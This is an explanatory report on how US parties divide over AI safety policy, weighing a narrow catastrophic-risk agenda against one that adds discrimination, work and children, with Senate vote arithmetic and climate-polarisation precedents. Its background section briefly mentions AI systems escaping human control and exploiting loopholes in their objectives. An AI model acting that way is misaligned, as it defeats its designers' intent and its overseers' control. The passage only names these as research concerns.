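# Party division over AI safety policy in the United States, and what a broader agenda does to bipartisan support

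## AI safety and the American parties: the background

AI safety is the work and policy meant to stop artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Members of the United States Congress began to organise around AI in 2017, at first with little sign of party conflict. By 2026 Republicans and Democrats disagreed about how much the government should do, and people on all sides disagreed about what "AI safety" covers. Some reserve the term for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over powerful systems. Others also include discrimination, lost jobs and harm to children. The choice of definition matters because very few federal laws can pass with only one party's votes. Advocates of regulation disagree about whether a longer list of harms gains or loses legislators' support.

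### A narrow and a broad agenda

A bill might have only one requirement, that before a company releases a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time), it must find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Testers might ask people without training in biology to plan the work, some with the model and some with an ordinary web search, and compare how far each group gets. If the model makes a large difference, the company would have to add safeguards or hold back the release.

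Under a second duty, employers who use software to rank job applicants would need an outside auditor to check it for bias. The auditor's basic check would be to compare selection rates between groups. If the software sends 30 of every 100 male applicants to interview and 18 of every 100 female applicants, the women's rate is 60% of the men's. Federal employment guidelines of 1978 treated a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. Legislators could adopt that threshold or another, and require the employer to justify or change the software when the ratio falls below it.

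The second duty broadens the bill's scope, which is the range of harms it sets out to address. The two duties have little in common beyond the technology. The weapons test applies to a handful of companies and concerns a catastrophic risk, meaning one of mass death or very large damage. Recent bills often set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or at $1 billion in damage. The case for the test rests largely on forecasts, while the audit, which applies to employers across the economy, concerns a harm that an auditor can count today.

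In July 2026 the office of Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, published *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), which covers national security, competition, consumer trust, retraining for workers, and the strain that data centres put on power and water. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, gave a list nearly as long in AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026). He wanted to protect working people, children online and communities near data centres, and to keep frontier models from doing enormous damage. His list did not include bias. Two agendas can be equally broad and still appeal to different people, depending on which harms they include.

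This report also uses "polarisation" strictly, to mean that the parties' positions have moved apart. If 70% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans favour some rule both this year and next year, the parties differ but have not polarised. If the figures instead move to 80% and 40%, they have. Measuring polarisation therefore requires repeated polls, because a single poll can show only whether the parties differ.

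### The researchers' quarrel of 2023

Researchers also disagreed about scope, and their dispute became public in March 2023. Those who study harm from AI belong to two communities, AI safety and AI ethics, which have different origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more capable than people might escape human control. Later researchers turned that worry into technical problems, such as systems that exploit loopholes in their objectives. AI ethics combines research and advocacy on present social harms such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. It draws on critical theory, the social study of technology and applied ethics, and its researchers often look for remedies in law and institutions as well as in the model. Both fields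 took firm shape from the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026).

An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, prompted the quarrel. Its signers, among them Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, asked AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In a passage reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), they asked whether people should automate away all the jobs and risk losing control of their civilisation.

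Within days, the Distributed AI Research Institute, DAIR (2023), published a reply from the ethics researchers behind "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They objected that the letter's signers had worried about imaginary digital minds and passed over existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

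The critics also wanted regulation. They asked for rules that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media and take responsibility for their products' outputs. They even endorsed the letter's proposal for watermarking and its statement that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. The two groups disagreed about which harms should come first. The safety side issued a stronger warning in May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and more than 350 other people signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023).

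Roytburg and Miller identify the main argument on each side. The "distraction" argument, from the ethics side, is that talent, money and attention are finite, so focusing on unlikely disasters delays justice for people whom AI harms now. The "scoping" argument, from the safety side, is that engineers cannot do much with a demand for justice or inclusion, because it does not specify a change to a model or its training. Neither argument is conclusive. The distraction argument depends on the total amount of attention being fixed, but concern about one risk might increase that total. The scoping argument applies to vague demands but not to precise ones, such as the hiring audit described above, which comes down to a ratio.

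Open hostility is rare in the research itself. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers from the two fields and used a language model to score how far each one engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 32 papers set out to discredit the other side, while 59 tried to find common ground. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one field. But their tables also show that 51% of authors with two or more papers in the set had used the vocabulary of both fields. In *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (2024), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas argue that the picture of two camps is in many ways inaccurate, and that sorting people into opposed groups makes a conflict worse.

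This dispute was not between Republicans and Democrats, but it meant that legislators who consulted experts in 2023 heard two lists of urgent harms, each backed by well-known researchers.

### What "bipartisan" has to mean in Congress

Sponsors can call a bill bipartisan if they include one member of each party, but passing it takes more support than that. The House of Representatives decides by simple majority, but in the Senate a minority can filibuster, which means blocking a bill by refusing to let debate end. The Senate can end a filibuster with a vote called cloture. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, sixteen senators file a motion, the Senate normally votes on the second day of session after that, and three-fifths of all senators, normally 60, must agree. Senators can filibuster most bills at least twice, first on the motion to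 take the bill up and then on the bill itself.

Democrats won the Senate in November 2026 and will hold 56 seats from January 2027 (Greene, 2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*). Most legislation needs 60 votes, so they will need at least four Republicans. The outgoing Republican majority was also short of 60. Budget reconciliation allows a party-line vote and is open to some of the new majority's priorities, according to Anews' *As US Democrats look to next era* (2026). It suits taxes and spending, but a duty to test AI models for weapons risk would be hard to present as a budget item.

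Democrats could also change the 60-vote rule, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, said on 1 December that his caucus would discuss it, but the president could still veto bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house, which is 67 senators if all of them vote. A lawyer quoted by the conservative outlet RedState, in *DOJ Veteran Calls Schumer's Bluff on Ending the Filibuster* (2026), concluded that bills passed with 51 votes would be symbolic. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) concludes that the veto could make any reform ineffective until 2029. Under the current rule, an AI bill in the next Congress needs either four Republican senators and President Trump's signature, or eleven Republican senators and two-thirds of the House. Both counts assume that every Democrat votes yes.

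The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, an early AI law that the House Science Committee (2026) cites in its papers for a hearing on AI policy, survived a veto as part of the annual defence bill. President Trump vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him in the last days of his first term.

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, complicates bargaining over AI bills. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over a conflicting state one, and Congress can choose how much room to leave the states. It can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. It can also bar state rules on a subject while putting little in their place. Most state legislatures need only a simple majority to pass a bill, so a state under one party's control can enact an AI law that would never get 60 votes in the U.S. Senate. Senators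 who like such laws have to weigh any federal bill against the state laws it would override, while those who dislike them may accept federal duties in exchange for preemption.

### Why a wider agenda changes the coalition

Three older ideas from political science help explain how the choice of harms to address might affect votes. One is issue ownership, the association of an issue with a party. Petrocik (1996), in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, expected candidates to stress the issues on which voters think better of their party than of the other. The parties had taken positions on racial discrimination, for instance, long before anyone used AI to rank job applicants. A bill that includes a hiring audit may therefore lead supporters and opponents of civil rights law to take sides on it, including people with no opinion about AI.

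Party cues, which are signals from a party's leaders about which side to take, work on people with less settled views. Supporters do not always follow them. When they do, it may be out of loyalty or because they infer that the party has picked the option closest to their values, as *Which Parties Can Lead Opinion?* explains. LSE Blogs (2019) described an experiment in which Democrats would back either a sales tax or an income tax, depending on which their party favoured. The party had less influence once the researchers told them that a sales tax is regressive, meaning that it takes a larger share of income from people who earn less. In a newer experiment, which NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) summarises, clear information about a policy also weakened cues, while urging people to think harder made no measurable difference. Few voters know what a frontier-model test involves,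 so it seems that cues could strongly affect opinion on AI policy.

The broadest of these ideas comes from E. E. Schattschneider's presidential address to the American Political Science Association, *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957). Schattschneider argued that if Tom and Dick are fighting and Harry steps in, the fight changes no matter what Harry does, and each newcomer changes it again. People who expect to win therefore try to keep a conflict small, while people who are losing try to bring in the public. By scope he meant the number of people in a fight, not the number of harms in a bill, but the two tend to grow together. The weapons test concerns AI developers and security officials. Adding the hiring audit would give employers, software vendors, civil rights groups and employment lawyers a reason to call their senators.

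Schattschneider also warned that strong conflicts displace weak ones. He thought the greatest danger to any new cause was a bigger and perhaps irrelevant conflict that takes over the public's attention and loyalty. People who want AI safety kept apart from older disputes fear this. We cannot judge from his theory whether they are right, because he held that a larger crowd changes the balance between the sides but left open which side would gain.

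Broadening a bill may or may not get it the votes it needs to proceed in the Senate. Suppose that 50 of the 56 Democrats and eight Republicans support a bill on weapons testing, for a total of 58. Its sponsors add a hiring audit, which brings in the other six Democrats. If two Republicans drop out because of the audit, the bill has 62 votes and can proceed. If five do, it has 59, one short of the 60 it needs. Winning legislators over with provisions they want for other reasons is called vote trading. Once all 56 Democrats support the bill, a further provision can add votes only if some Republicans want it.

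### The cross-party years

For several years the parties had little to bargain over in AI policy. John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, founded the House AI Caucus in May 2017 to "inform policymakers" about the effects of the technology (Congressman Delaney's office, *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress*). Nextgov noted that it was unusual for a caucus to have no clear legislative agenda (*Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction*, 2017). That December, Delaney, Olson and three senators from both parties introduced the FUTURE of AI Act, which would have set up an advisory committee (Senator Cantwell's office, *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Further Understand and Promote Development*, 2017). Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Rob Portman, a Republican, formed a matching caucus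 in the Senate in 2019. Olson told an industry forum that AI was neither a Democratic nor a Republican issue but "an American issue" (GovCIO Media, *AI Caucus Co-Chairs*).

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) offers an explanation for the calm. Between 2017 and 2022, AI had no settled coalitions or party cues and did not clearly belong to any existing policy field. Sponsors could choose which field to place a bill in, and they did well when they avoided the most polarised fields and relied on witnesses whom both parties trusted, especially academics. The paper suggests that sponsors later had less of this freedom because AI became attached to subjects associated with one party, lobbyists became better organised, and legislators moved from study and consultation to firmer regulation.

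The last big product of the cross-party period, a 31-page Senate "roadmap" for AI policy, fits that account. In the autumn of 2023 Schumer, then majority leader, and Heinrich convened nine "AI Insight Forums" with two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and heard from more than 150 experts. The four senators published the roadmap on 15 May 2024. Its proposals were broad, as the detailed list in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) shows. The senators wanted civil rights and consumer law to apply to AI, and legislation against AI-made images of child sexual abuse. They proposed retraining for workers and a possible ban on "social scoring", the rating of citizens by their behaviour. They also asked for money for the US AI Safety Institute, a framework for export controls on powerful systems, and a better definition of artificial general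 intelligence.

The senators' most prominent proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence, as quoted by MeriTalk, though AP later described the sum as covering three years. They were far more cautious about imposing duties on companies. The Hill's *Schumer releases long-awaited AI roadmap* described the document as "light on calls for specific regulations", and much of it encourages committees to "consider" or "explore" legislation. On discrimination, the senators asked committees to look for gaps in existing law and to place case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses "if necessary". A Republican could endorse that wording without voting to require hiring audits. Schumer said that committees would write the bills one by one, and AP found in September 2026 that there had been little follow-up.

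The roadmap is therefore weak evidence that a broad agenda can keep the support of both parties. Two senators from each party endorsed it, and it covered both civil rights and national security. But it imposed no new obligations on employers or AI companies, so the senators gave up almost nothing at that stage by agreeing to a broad agenda.

### Events to December 2026

- **May 2017:** Delaney and Olson found the House AI Caucus.
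- **2019:** Heinrich and Portman form the Senate AI Caucus.
- **January 2021:** Congress enacts the National AI Initiative Act within the defence bill.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter calling for a pause.
- **October 2023:** President Biden signs an executive order on AI oversight.
- **May 2024:** Schumer's working group publishes its roadmap, and Colorado enacts a law against algorithmic discrimination.
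- **September 2024:** California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk from frontier models.
- **December 2024:** A House task force with members from both parties delivers its report on AI.
- **January 2025:** President Trump rescinds Biden's order.
- **June 2025:** The Commerce Department renames the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- **July 2025:** The Senate votes 99–1 to strip a moratorium on the enforcement of state AI laws from a budget bill.
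- **September 2025:** California enacts SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety plans.
- **December 2025:** President Trump signs an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.
- **September 2026:** The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI call for more government oversight, while Republican and Democratic senators negotiate over a bill.
- **November 2026:** Democrats win both houses of Congress.

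There are four competing views on what explains this history and what reformers should do next. Some advocates would limit the agenda to security and catastrophic risk. They argue that both parties fear weapons and foreign rivals, and that adding any other harm to the agenda risks losing votes. Others would include fairness, work and children, arguing that those harms are already happening and that addressing them attracts voters and legislators who would not be moved by a remote catastrophe. Many conservatives object to "AI safety" itself, which they see as a way to pass social policy that could not win on its own. A fourth view is that the breadth of the agenda matters little, and that the parties divide over something else, such as the power of government, the AI industry's influence or the president's wishes.

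## The case for limiting the agenda to security and catastrophic risk

Advocates of a narrow agenda want AI safety bills to deal only with security and catastrophic risk, because they expect Republicans to abandon a bill that takes on causes associated with the left. They can still think discrimination and job loss are important, and support separate bills on those harms.

### Keeping a second cause out

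One version of the argument comes from the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people who work on AI risk. It borrows a theory from the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. In their theory, some policy issues are handled as technical matters by a small circle of agencies, committees and interest groups, who change policy in small steps. Others are fought over by the parties in public, and policy on them can change suddenly for ideological reasons. The forum argument's example of an issue that moved from the first group to the second is gun control, which was largely a question of crime prevention until 1977, when the National Rifle Association turned from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms.

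On this view, association with AI ethics is one of the most likely ways for AI safety to become partisan too, because research on biased models already has a left-wing reputation. In the worst case, opposition to AI safety would become part of one party's ideology. The forum advises safety advocates neither to join the ethics researchers in one movement nor to appear to oppose them. That would be hard, since the quarrel of 2023 made the two groups look like rivals within days. Gun politics gives some reason to doubt the worst case, because supporters of both parties still favour certain restrictions, such as keeping guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders.

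*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a forum essay of July 2026, proposes a stricter rule. The essayist imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth in 2035. She goes on television, testifies before Congress and founds an institute to deflect it, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform. She may be right about zoning, but people would begin to doubt the asteroid and come to see it as one more political cause. The essayist believes that many leading figures in AI safety do the same when they comment publicly on housing, foreign conflicts and campus culture.

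The essayist accepts that the movement must engage in politics, because it asks governments to regulate computing power, control exports and sign treaties with rivals. The essay calls this work "load-bearing" politics, because the movement cannot reach its aim without it. Everything else is "hobby politics", however sound the opinions may be. Any member's hobby politics reduces the whole movement's credibility with people who do not already agree. The essayist proposes three rules. Safety organisations should take no position on other subjects and endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI safety. People in public roles should keep their other causes to themselves, and more strictly the more public the role. The movement should recruit champions on both the left and the right, because an appeal to universal values will not be enough.

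The essay's examples of hobby politics all lie outside AI, whereas an audit of hiring software is plainly AI policy. The case against such an audit therefore has to rest on the essay's test, which is whether the movement can prevent a catastrophe without the measure. It can, so the audit is not essential. The essayist nearly said this in a reply to a reader, contrasting a technology that might end the world with one that produces deepfakes and other nasty but survivable harms.

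The AI safety advocate Max Winga sees a similar problem in technical work. A lot of effort goes into stopping models from using offensive language. Winga thinks this work has almost nothing to do with making a superintelligent system safe, but that it has damaged the reputation of technical safety research.

### How one provision could cost a majority

Suppose that senators add the hiring audit to a bill that requires weapons tests of frontier models. Employers' groups and conservative organisations that have long opposed rules of this kind would then oppose the bill. An AI company that dislikes the weapons test would find it awkward to campaign against a check for biological weapons, but it could attack the audit and describe the whole bill as left-wing social policy. Republican senators may then become suspicious of the test as well, wondering whether the sponsors exaggerated a warning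 about mass death to pass a rule on discrimination. Once party leaders have taken sides, removing the audit may not win back the lost votes.

Broadening a bill could lose more votes than it gains. In a hypothetical chamber of 100 members, where a bill needs 60 votes to pass, a narrow bill has 65, from 40 Democrats and 25 Republicans. Its sponsors then add a fairness duty, which wins 8 more Democrats but loses 20 Republicans. The bill now has 53 votes, from 48 Democrats and 5 Republicans, and fails.

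In general, if a bill starts with *S* votes and needs *T*, and an addition gains *G* votes and loses *L*, the bill can still pass only if *S* + *G* − *L* is at least *T*. Here the sponsors had 5 votes to spare and gained 8, so the bill could still pass if it lost 13 Republicans, but not 14. The 8 new Democrats didn't help it pass, because it already had enough votes. This is why the narrow strategy looks best for a bill that is already above the threshold. A narrow bill with only 55 votes would fail anyway, so its sponsors might reasonably try any addition that could gain at least 5 more votes than it lost.

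The example also assumes that 40 Democrats would vote for a bill that leaves discrimination out. If 10 of them refused, the narrow bill would fall to 55 votes. Advocates on both sides are therefore guessing at *G* and *L*, and votes on state AI bills can help check those guesses.

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI policy, has a different worry, that a broad coalition may win and pass the wrong law. In September 2025, he argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* against any attempt to create a mass movement for AI safety. He expects few people to march over the technical case for loss of control, so organisers would have to draw on fears about jobs, inequality, the environment and big technology companies. Those concerns are easier to campaign on and could take over the movement, turning it into what he calls an "everything bagel". Opponents could also blame careful policy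 organisations for anything foolish that protesters did.

Leicht adds that the right safety policy changes with the technology. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed amount of computing power used in training, would have ended up defending an unworkable demand. A small group of experts can drop such a demand quickly, but a mass movement tends to treat dropping it as betrayal.

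In *Seductive Salience* (2026), Leicht applied this to legislation. People with very different motives could defeat the moratorium on state AI laws together because they only had to agree that they disliked it. They do not agree on what a federal law should require. Leicht argues that frontier safety rules need precision and that a clumsy version could do harm, for instance by leading companies to keep their strongest models for internal use, where the public has less influence over them. He would keep such rules out of the public eye for as long as possible.

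Leicht still wants the other harms addressed, but he recommends that separate organisations do this, each with its own constituency. He gives the example of Encode, a youth group that made progress on legislation about child sexual abuse material. Artists could campaign on copyright and unions on work. Congress might then still deal with many kinds of harm, but in separate bills, so that an unpopular provision in one could not prevent another from passing.

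### What happened to climate change

Climate change is the essayist's main precedent. Campaigners made the most universal appeal they could, to the survival of the planet and the future of children, but the parties still divided. The essayist gives three reasons. Industries that stood to lose money spent decades presenting climate policy as a left-wing hobby. The proposed solutions, such as regulation and international agreements, resembled policies the left already wanted. And activists took up so many other causes that wavering Republicans came to see climate policy as part of a package they disliked.

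Before the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 international treaty on emissions, supporters of the two parties held much the same beliefs about climate change. In Gallup polls, the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who worried a great deal about it then grew from 14 percentage points in 2000 to 49 in 2017.

Political scientists disagree with parts of the essayist's explanation. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an automated analysis of news coverage. They found that scepticism among Republicans followed signals from party leaders, especially Democrats. In their experiment with 3,000 Americans, Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science reported more doubt about it.

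The Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization* examines news articles from 1984 to 2014. People who denied climate science appeared in no more than a quarter of them. Industry groups appeared more often over time, but only 16% of their messages denied the science. Republican politicians were mostly ambiguous in the early years, and under George W. Bush, fewer than 20% of their messages cast doubt on climate science. Democrats were almost unanimous in favour of action, and at times they featured in more than half of all climate stories. Republican voters therefore heard about the issue mainly from politicians they distrusted.

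Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, was the most prominent. His documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, when about 75% of Republicans viewed him unfavourably. The next year he featured in nearly a quarter of network television broadcasts on climate change and in more than half of Fox News's stories about it. This weakens the case for the narrow strategy, because the film stuck closely to a single subject. A single-cause campaign can still divide the parties if its best-known voices are politicians from one side. The history supports the essayist's third rule, on finding champions in both parties, more than the rule against other causes.

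Merkley and Stecula's evidence does not rule out the industry's influence, however. They measured what reached the public through the news, and they accept that organised denial may have had an important influence on Republican office holders, who matter more than viewers to a bill in Congress. Their polling analysis mainly shows that Democratic signals came before Republican doubt, and many other things changed in the same years. The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect, though a single survey cannot reproduce a decade of news.

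*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) supports the view that people learn these divisions from political leaders. How much news conservatives followed was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their rejection of evolution. This suggests that party cues have the most influence on new and complicated subjects, such as AI. Advocates cannot fully control those cues. *Time to Wake Up* (2021) studied speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015 and found that news stories and outside events shifted the climate agenda there, for better and for worse.

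None of this work measures whether the activists' other causes did any damage, but experiments on combined policies come closer. UC Santa Barbara's *Climate change policies lose popularity when combined with pausing regulations* describes a study in which researchers asked 2,521 American adults about four climate policies. Some people saw a climate policy alone, and others saw it paired with an infrastructure, redistribution or social justice measure, or with a pause in new environmental regulations. The social justice measures included race and gender quotas for infrastructure contracts.

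According to Anthropocene Magazine's *When it comes to climate action beware the policy bundle* (2024), adding social justice reduced support among conservatives and moderates and did not increase it among liberals, so *L* was positive and *G* was zero. This is the best evidence in the climate literature for leaving fairness out of an AI bill, although a quota is probably more divisive than an audit in which an employer is asked to explain an unequal result. Pausing regulations reduced support among liberals and moderates without increasing it among conservatives, which narrowed the gap between the two sides but lowered overall support. An AI bill could likewise become both less polarising and less popular, so a smaller gap between the parties is a poor goal in itself.

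The same experiment is evidence against a general rule that narrower proposals win more support. Climate policies were about as popular with infrastructure spending or economic redistribution attached as they were alone. An earlier study, *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (Bergquist et al., 2020), tested 40 climate, social and economic policies in various combinations on a sample of 2,476 Americans. Its abstract, as reproduced in an Auburn University lecture announcement, reports that adding affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee raised support for climate policy, with particularly large gains among people of color.

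Economic help therefore seems safer to add than measures defined by race or sex. If the pattern holds for AI, retraining for displaced workers might not reduce support for a bill, while a hiring audit could reduce it considerably. But both studies surveyed members of the public, who do not face lobbyists or primary elections, and senators may react more strongly to either provision.

State politics gives another reason for caution about the analogy, because legislators could still cooperate on particular climate measures after the national parties had divided. *Advancing bipartisan decarbonization policies* (Marshall and Burgess, 2022) examined 418 climate bills that states enacted and 450 that failed, and Marshall told UC Santa Barbara that a third of the bills had passed with co-sponsors from both parties. This is evidence against the essayist's claim that a polarised issue is a stalled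 one, although most of the bills needed only a simple majority.

### Objections and replies

Environmental politics divides people differently in different countries. One of the essay's readers pointed to Reform UK, a right-wing British party whose prospective voters split almost evenly for and against climate action. The reader thought calling regulation a left-wing idea was too crude, and suggested that AI safety might instead divide nationalists from internationalists.

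The British case weakens the claim that climate solutions were bound to repel the right, and fits better with the view that party leaders decide much of the outcome. Tesler compared countries as well as periods, and found that public opinion on global warming varied with the signals people received. An advocate of the narrow agenda can also reply that the analogy has to hold only in the United States, where the bill needs votes. The suggestion about nationalists is harder to answer. Export controls suit people who want to beat China, while a treaty with China suits people who want countries to cooperate, and the essayist's list of essential politics includes both. An agenda confined to catastrophic risk could still split over which to pursue.

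Another reader thought the movement was seeking support from the wrong side. This reader argued that the left already wanted to restrict AI, while the right talked about China mainly to justify an arms race, and that by avoiding the left, safety-minded people had ended up working for the companies racing to build AI. The essayist replied that much of the left considers AI a scam and so rejects the premise that it is powerful enough to be dangerous, and named Republicans who had expressed serious concern, including Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron DeSantis. The reader answered that the left includes a wide range of views, and the essayist agreed that some prominent figures on the left, such as Senator Bernie Sanders, are outspoken about the risk of extinction.

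The essayist's practical argument was that Republicans would hold power until at least 2028. The Democrats' victory in November 2026 makes allies on the left more valuable, but some Republican support is still necessary.

People also disagree about which causes are essential to preventing a catastrophe. One commenter observed that many people in AI safety regard their causes as a single problem, or as results of one root cause, such as society's failure to coordinate. Someone who expects a small group to cause disaster by using AI to seize power would consider limits on corporate power essential, while someone who expects disaster from a system that escapes human control might consider them a distraction. The essayist's test can therefore sort causes only for people who already agree on how a catastrophe would happen.

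Safety advocates who keep their distance from AI ethics may also be giving up a willing ally. According to *The current AI strategic landscape*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, ethics researchers increasingly share the safety side's concerns, and the safety side pays more attention to social problems than it used to. How much this matters depends on whether the ethics community can win over legislators who would otherwise vote no.

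Silence on politics also has drawbacks. *Politics is an EA blindspot* argues that nonpartisan norms in public discussion and funding leave the effective altruism community with a poor understanding of the U.S. government, which is probably the most important actor for any of its causes. People take political developments less seriously when nobody discusses them, and research that depends on understanding them does not get done. An organisation could reduce this problem by studying party politics in private while staying neutral in public, but that would not help the funders and newcomers who learn from public debate.

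Leicht wants to keep frontier safety rules out of public attention. The most practical objection is that AI companies can spend heavily to block regulation, and without public pressure legislators may have little reason to resist them. Leicht accepts that it is rational for advocates facing such opposition to turn to the public. He replies that companies should compromise early, because the populist laws that follow a public fight would be worse for them. But this gives companies a reason to bargain only if they expect that fight. He is also uneasy about delaying the public's say over so important a technology, but he defends the delay by arguing that elected representatives may work out a policy first and let voters judge the result. Merkley and Stecula describe the same trade-off, in which the attention that pushes politicians to act on an issue also tends to divide them over it.

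## The case for an agenda that includes fairness, work and children

Civil rights groups, trade unions, many AI ethics researchers and much of the Democratic Party want AI law to deal with discrimination, work and children as well as catastrophic risk. Some argue that leaving these harms out would be unjust, because people suffer them now and Congress would be choosing to ignore them. Others argue that present and future harms both come from the power of a few companies, so the same rules could reduce both. Some also make the strategic argument that a bill that covers more harms gives more people a reason to support it. Those who want a narrower agenda have replies to all three arguments.

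### Harms that people already suffer

In July 2026, thirty organisations wrote to House Democrats' commission on AI. The signers include the Leadership Conference, a coalition of more than 240 civil rights groups, and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. Their letter, the Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026), cites AI systems that advised landlords to reject qualified Black and Latino renters and others that wrongly ended disabled people's benefits. Damon Hewitt, who leads the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, says that algorithms now help decide who gets a mortgage, medical care or a job, and that AI tools have already disproportionately harmed Black people and other people of colour.

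The signers of the letter list several ways software can discriminate without being programmed to. If developers train a face-recognition system mostly on white faces, it will have too little data about everyone else. Hiring software may label applicants as qualified only when they resemble past hires, most of whom were white. In "predictive policing", a program sends officers to an area, the officers record more crime there, and the higher figures lead the program to send even more.

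For this reason the signers want Congress to write disparate impact liability into law. This doctrine lets people sue over a practice that falls more heavily on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The unequal selection rates in the hiring example might support such a claim. The Trump administration is trying to end this kind of liability. If it succeeds, a rejected applicant would have to show that somebody meant to discriminate, which the signers consider nearly impossible. The signers also want independent bias audits in housing, employment, credit, health care and other fields, a right for individuals to sue, and money for retraining.

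On this view, leaving discrimination out of a bill is not neutral, because Congress is deciding whose injuries deserve a federal remedy. The argument is strongest when the bill also preempts state law, because a job applicant in a state with its own bias rules could then lose a protection because Congress passed a law about biological weapons. The signers therefore oppose any preemption.

Civil rights advocates make this complaint about Democrats too. In 2025 Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, published a plan called "AI for America". Leading AI companies would pay into a fund for retraining and higher unemployment benefits, and government agencies might test products before release. The plan included a passage on "combatting bias and exploitation", but Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said in Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* that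 the plan lacked a robust view of AI in banking, education, employment and housing. Venzke wished that Kelly had treated discrimination as part of public trust.

Eight groups made the complaint more sharply in August 2026, when the Senate Commerce Committee took up several technology bills that would protect the privacy of people under 18. They wrote in the Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026) that "guardrails absent civil rights protections are not meaningful guardrails."

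Advocates of a narrow agenda can accept all of these facts and still want a separate bill on discrimination. They reason that if a hiring audit requirement defeats a bill that also requires weapons tests, neither measure protects anyone. Supporters of the broad agenda answer that Congress never gets to the separate bill. Five Democratic senators introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* in December 2025. In September 2026, LegiScan's *US SB3308*, a page that tracks the bill, still showed it in committee with the same five sponsors.

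The bill's failure to advance supports both sides' arguments. It suggests that leaving the provision for another bill may in practice mean going without it, but also that the provision would win few Republican votes for any bill that included it. The moral argument gives Congress a strong reason to act on discrimination, but it doesn't show that Congress should do so in the same bill as the weapons test, unless that bill would remove existing state protections.

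### Do present and future harms have the same source?

Some people on the safety side support the broad agenda for a different reason. Soon after the release of GPT-4, a writer who works on solar geoengineering (ways to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight) argued that AI systems can harm people only because companies build them and others use them. The writer added that a few companies make the most important of these decisions with little outside oversight, so anyone who wants to reduce harm of any kind has to limit what those companies can do on their own authority.

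The writer thinks this makes the scientific disagreement between the two communities politically unimportant. Some ethics researchers regard today's models as crude mimics of text, while some safety researchers believe superintelligence is close. But a crude system in charge of nuclear weapons could also cause a catastrophe, and the same companies would profit from the hype whichever side is right. The proposed remedies are also the same. Controls on computing power, competition law, liability for what models produce, and support for copyright suits could each restrain a company, whichever danger their supporters fear most.

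Each community would also gain from the other. Ethics researchers identified corporate power as the problem early and did more to reduce the excitement about AI. Safety researchers developed methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers like the ones rated highly. The writer doubts that this method does much to prevent loss of control, but credits it with making models behave more ethically. Some civil rights advocates also argue on engineering grounds that a biased system is unreliable and that nobody should trust its decisions.

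The argument works well for rules that apply to many kinds of harm. Employees who can report dangers without losing their jobs can report a biased product as well as a weapons risk their company has concealed. Outside access to models, prompt accident reports and liability for damage also help against a range of harms.

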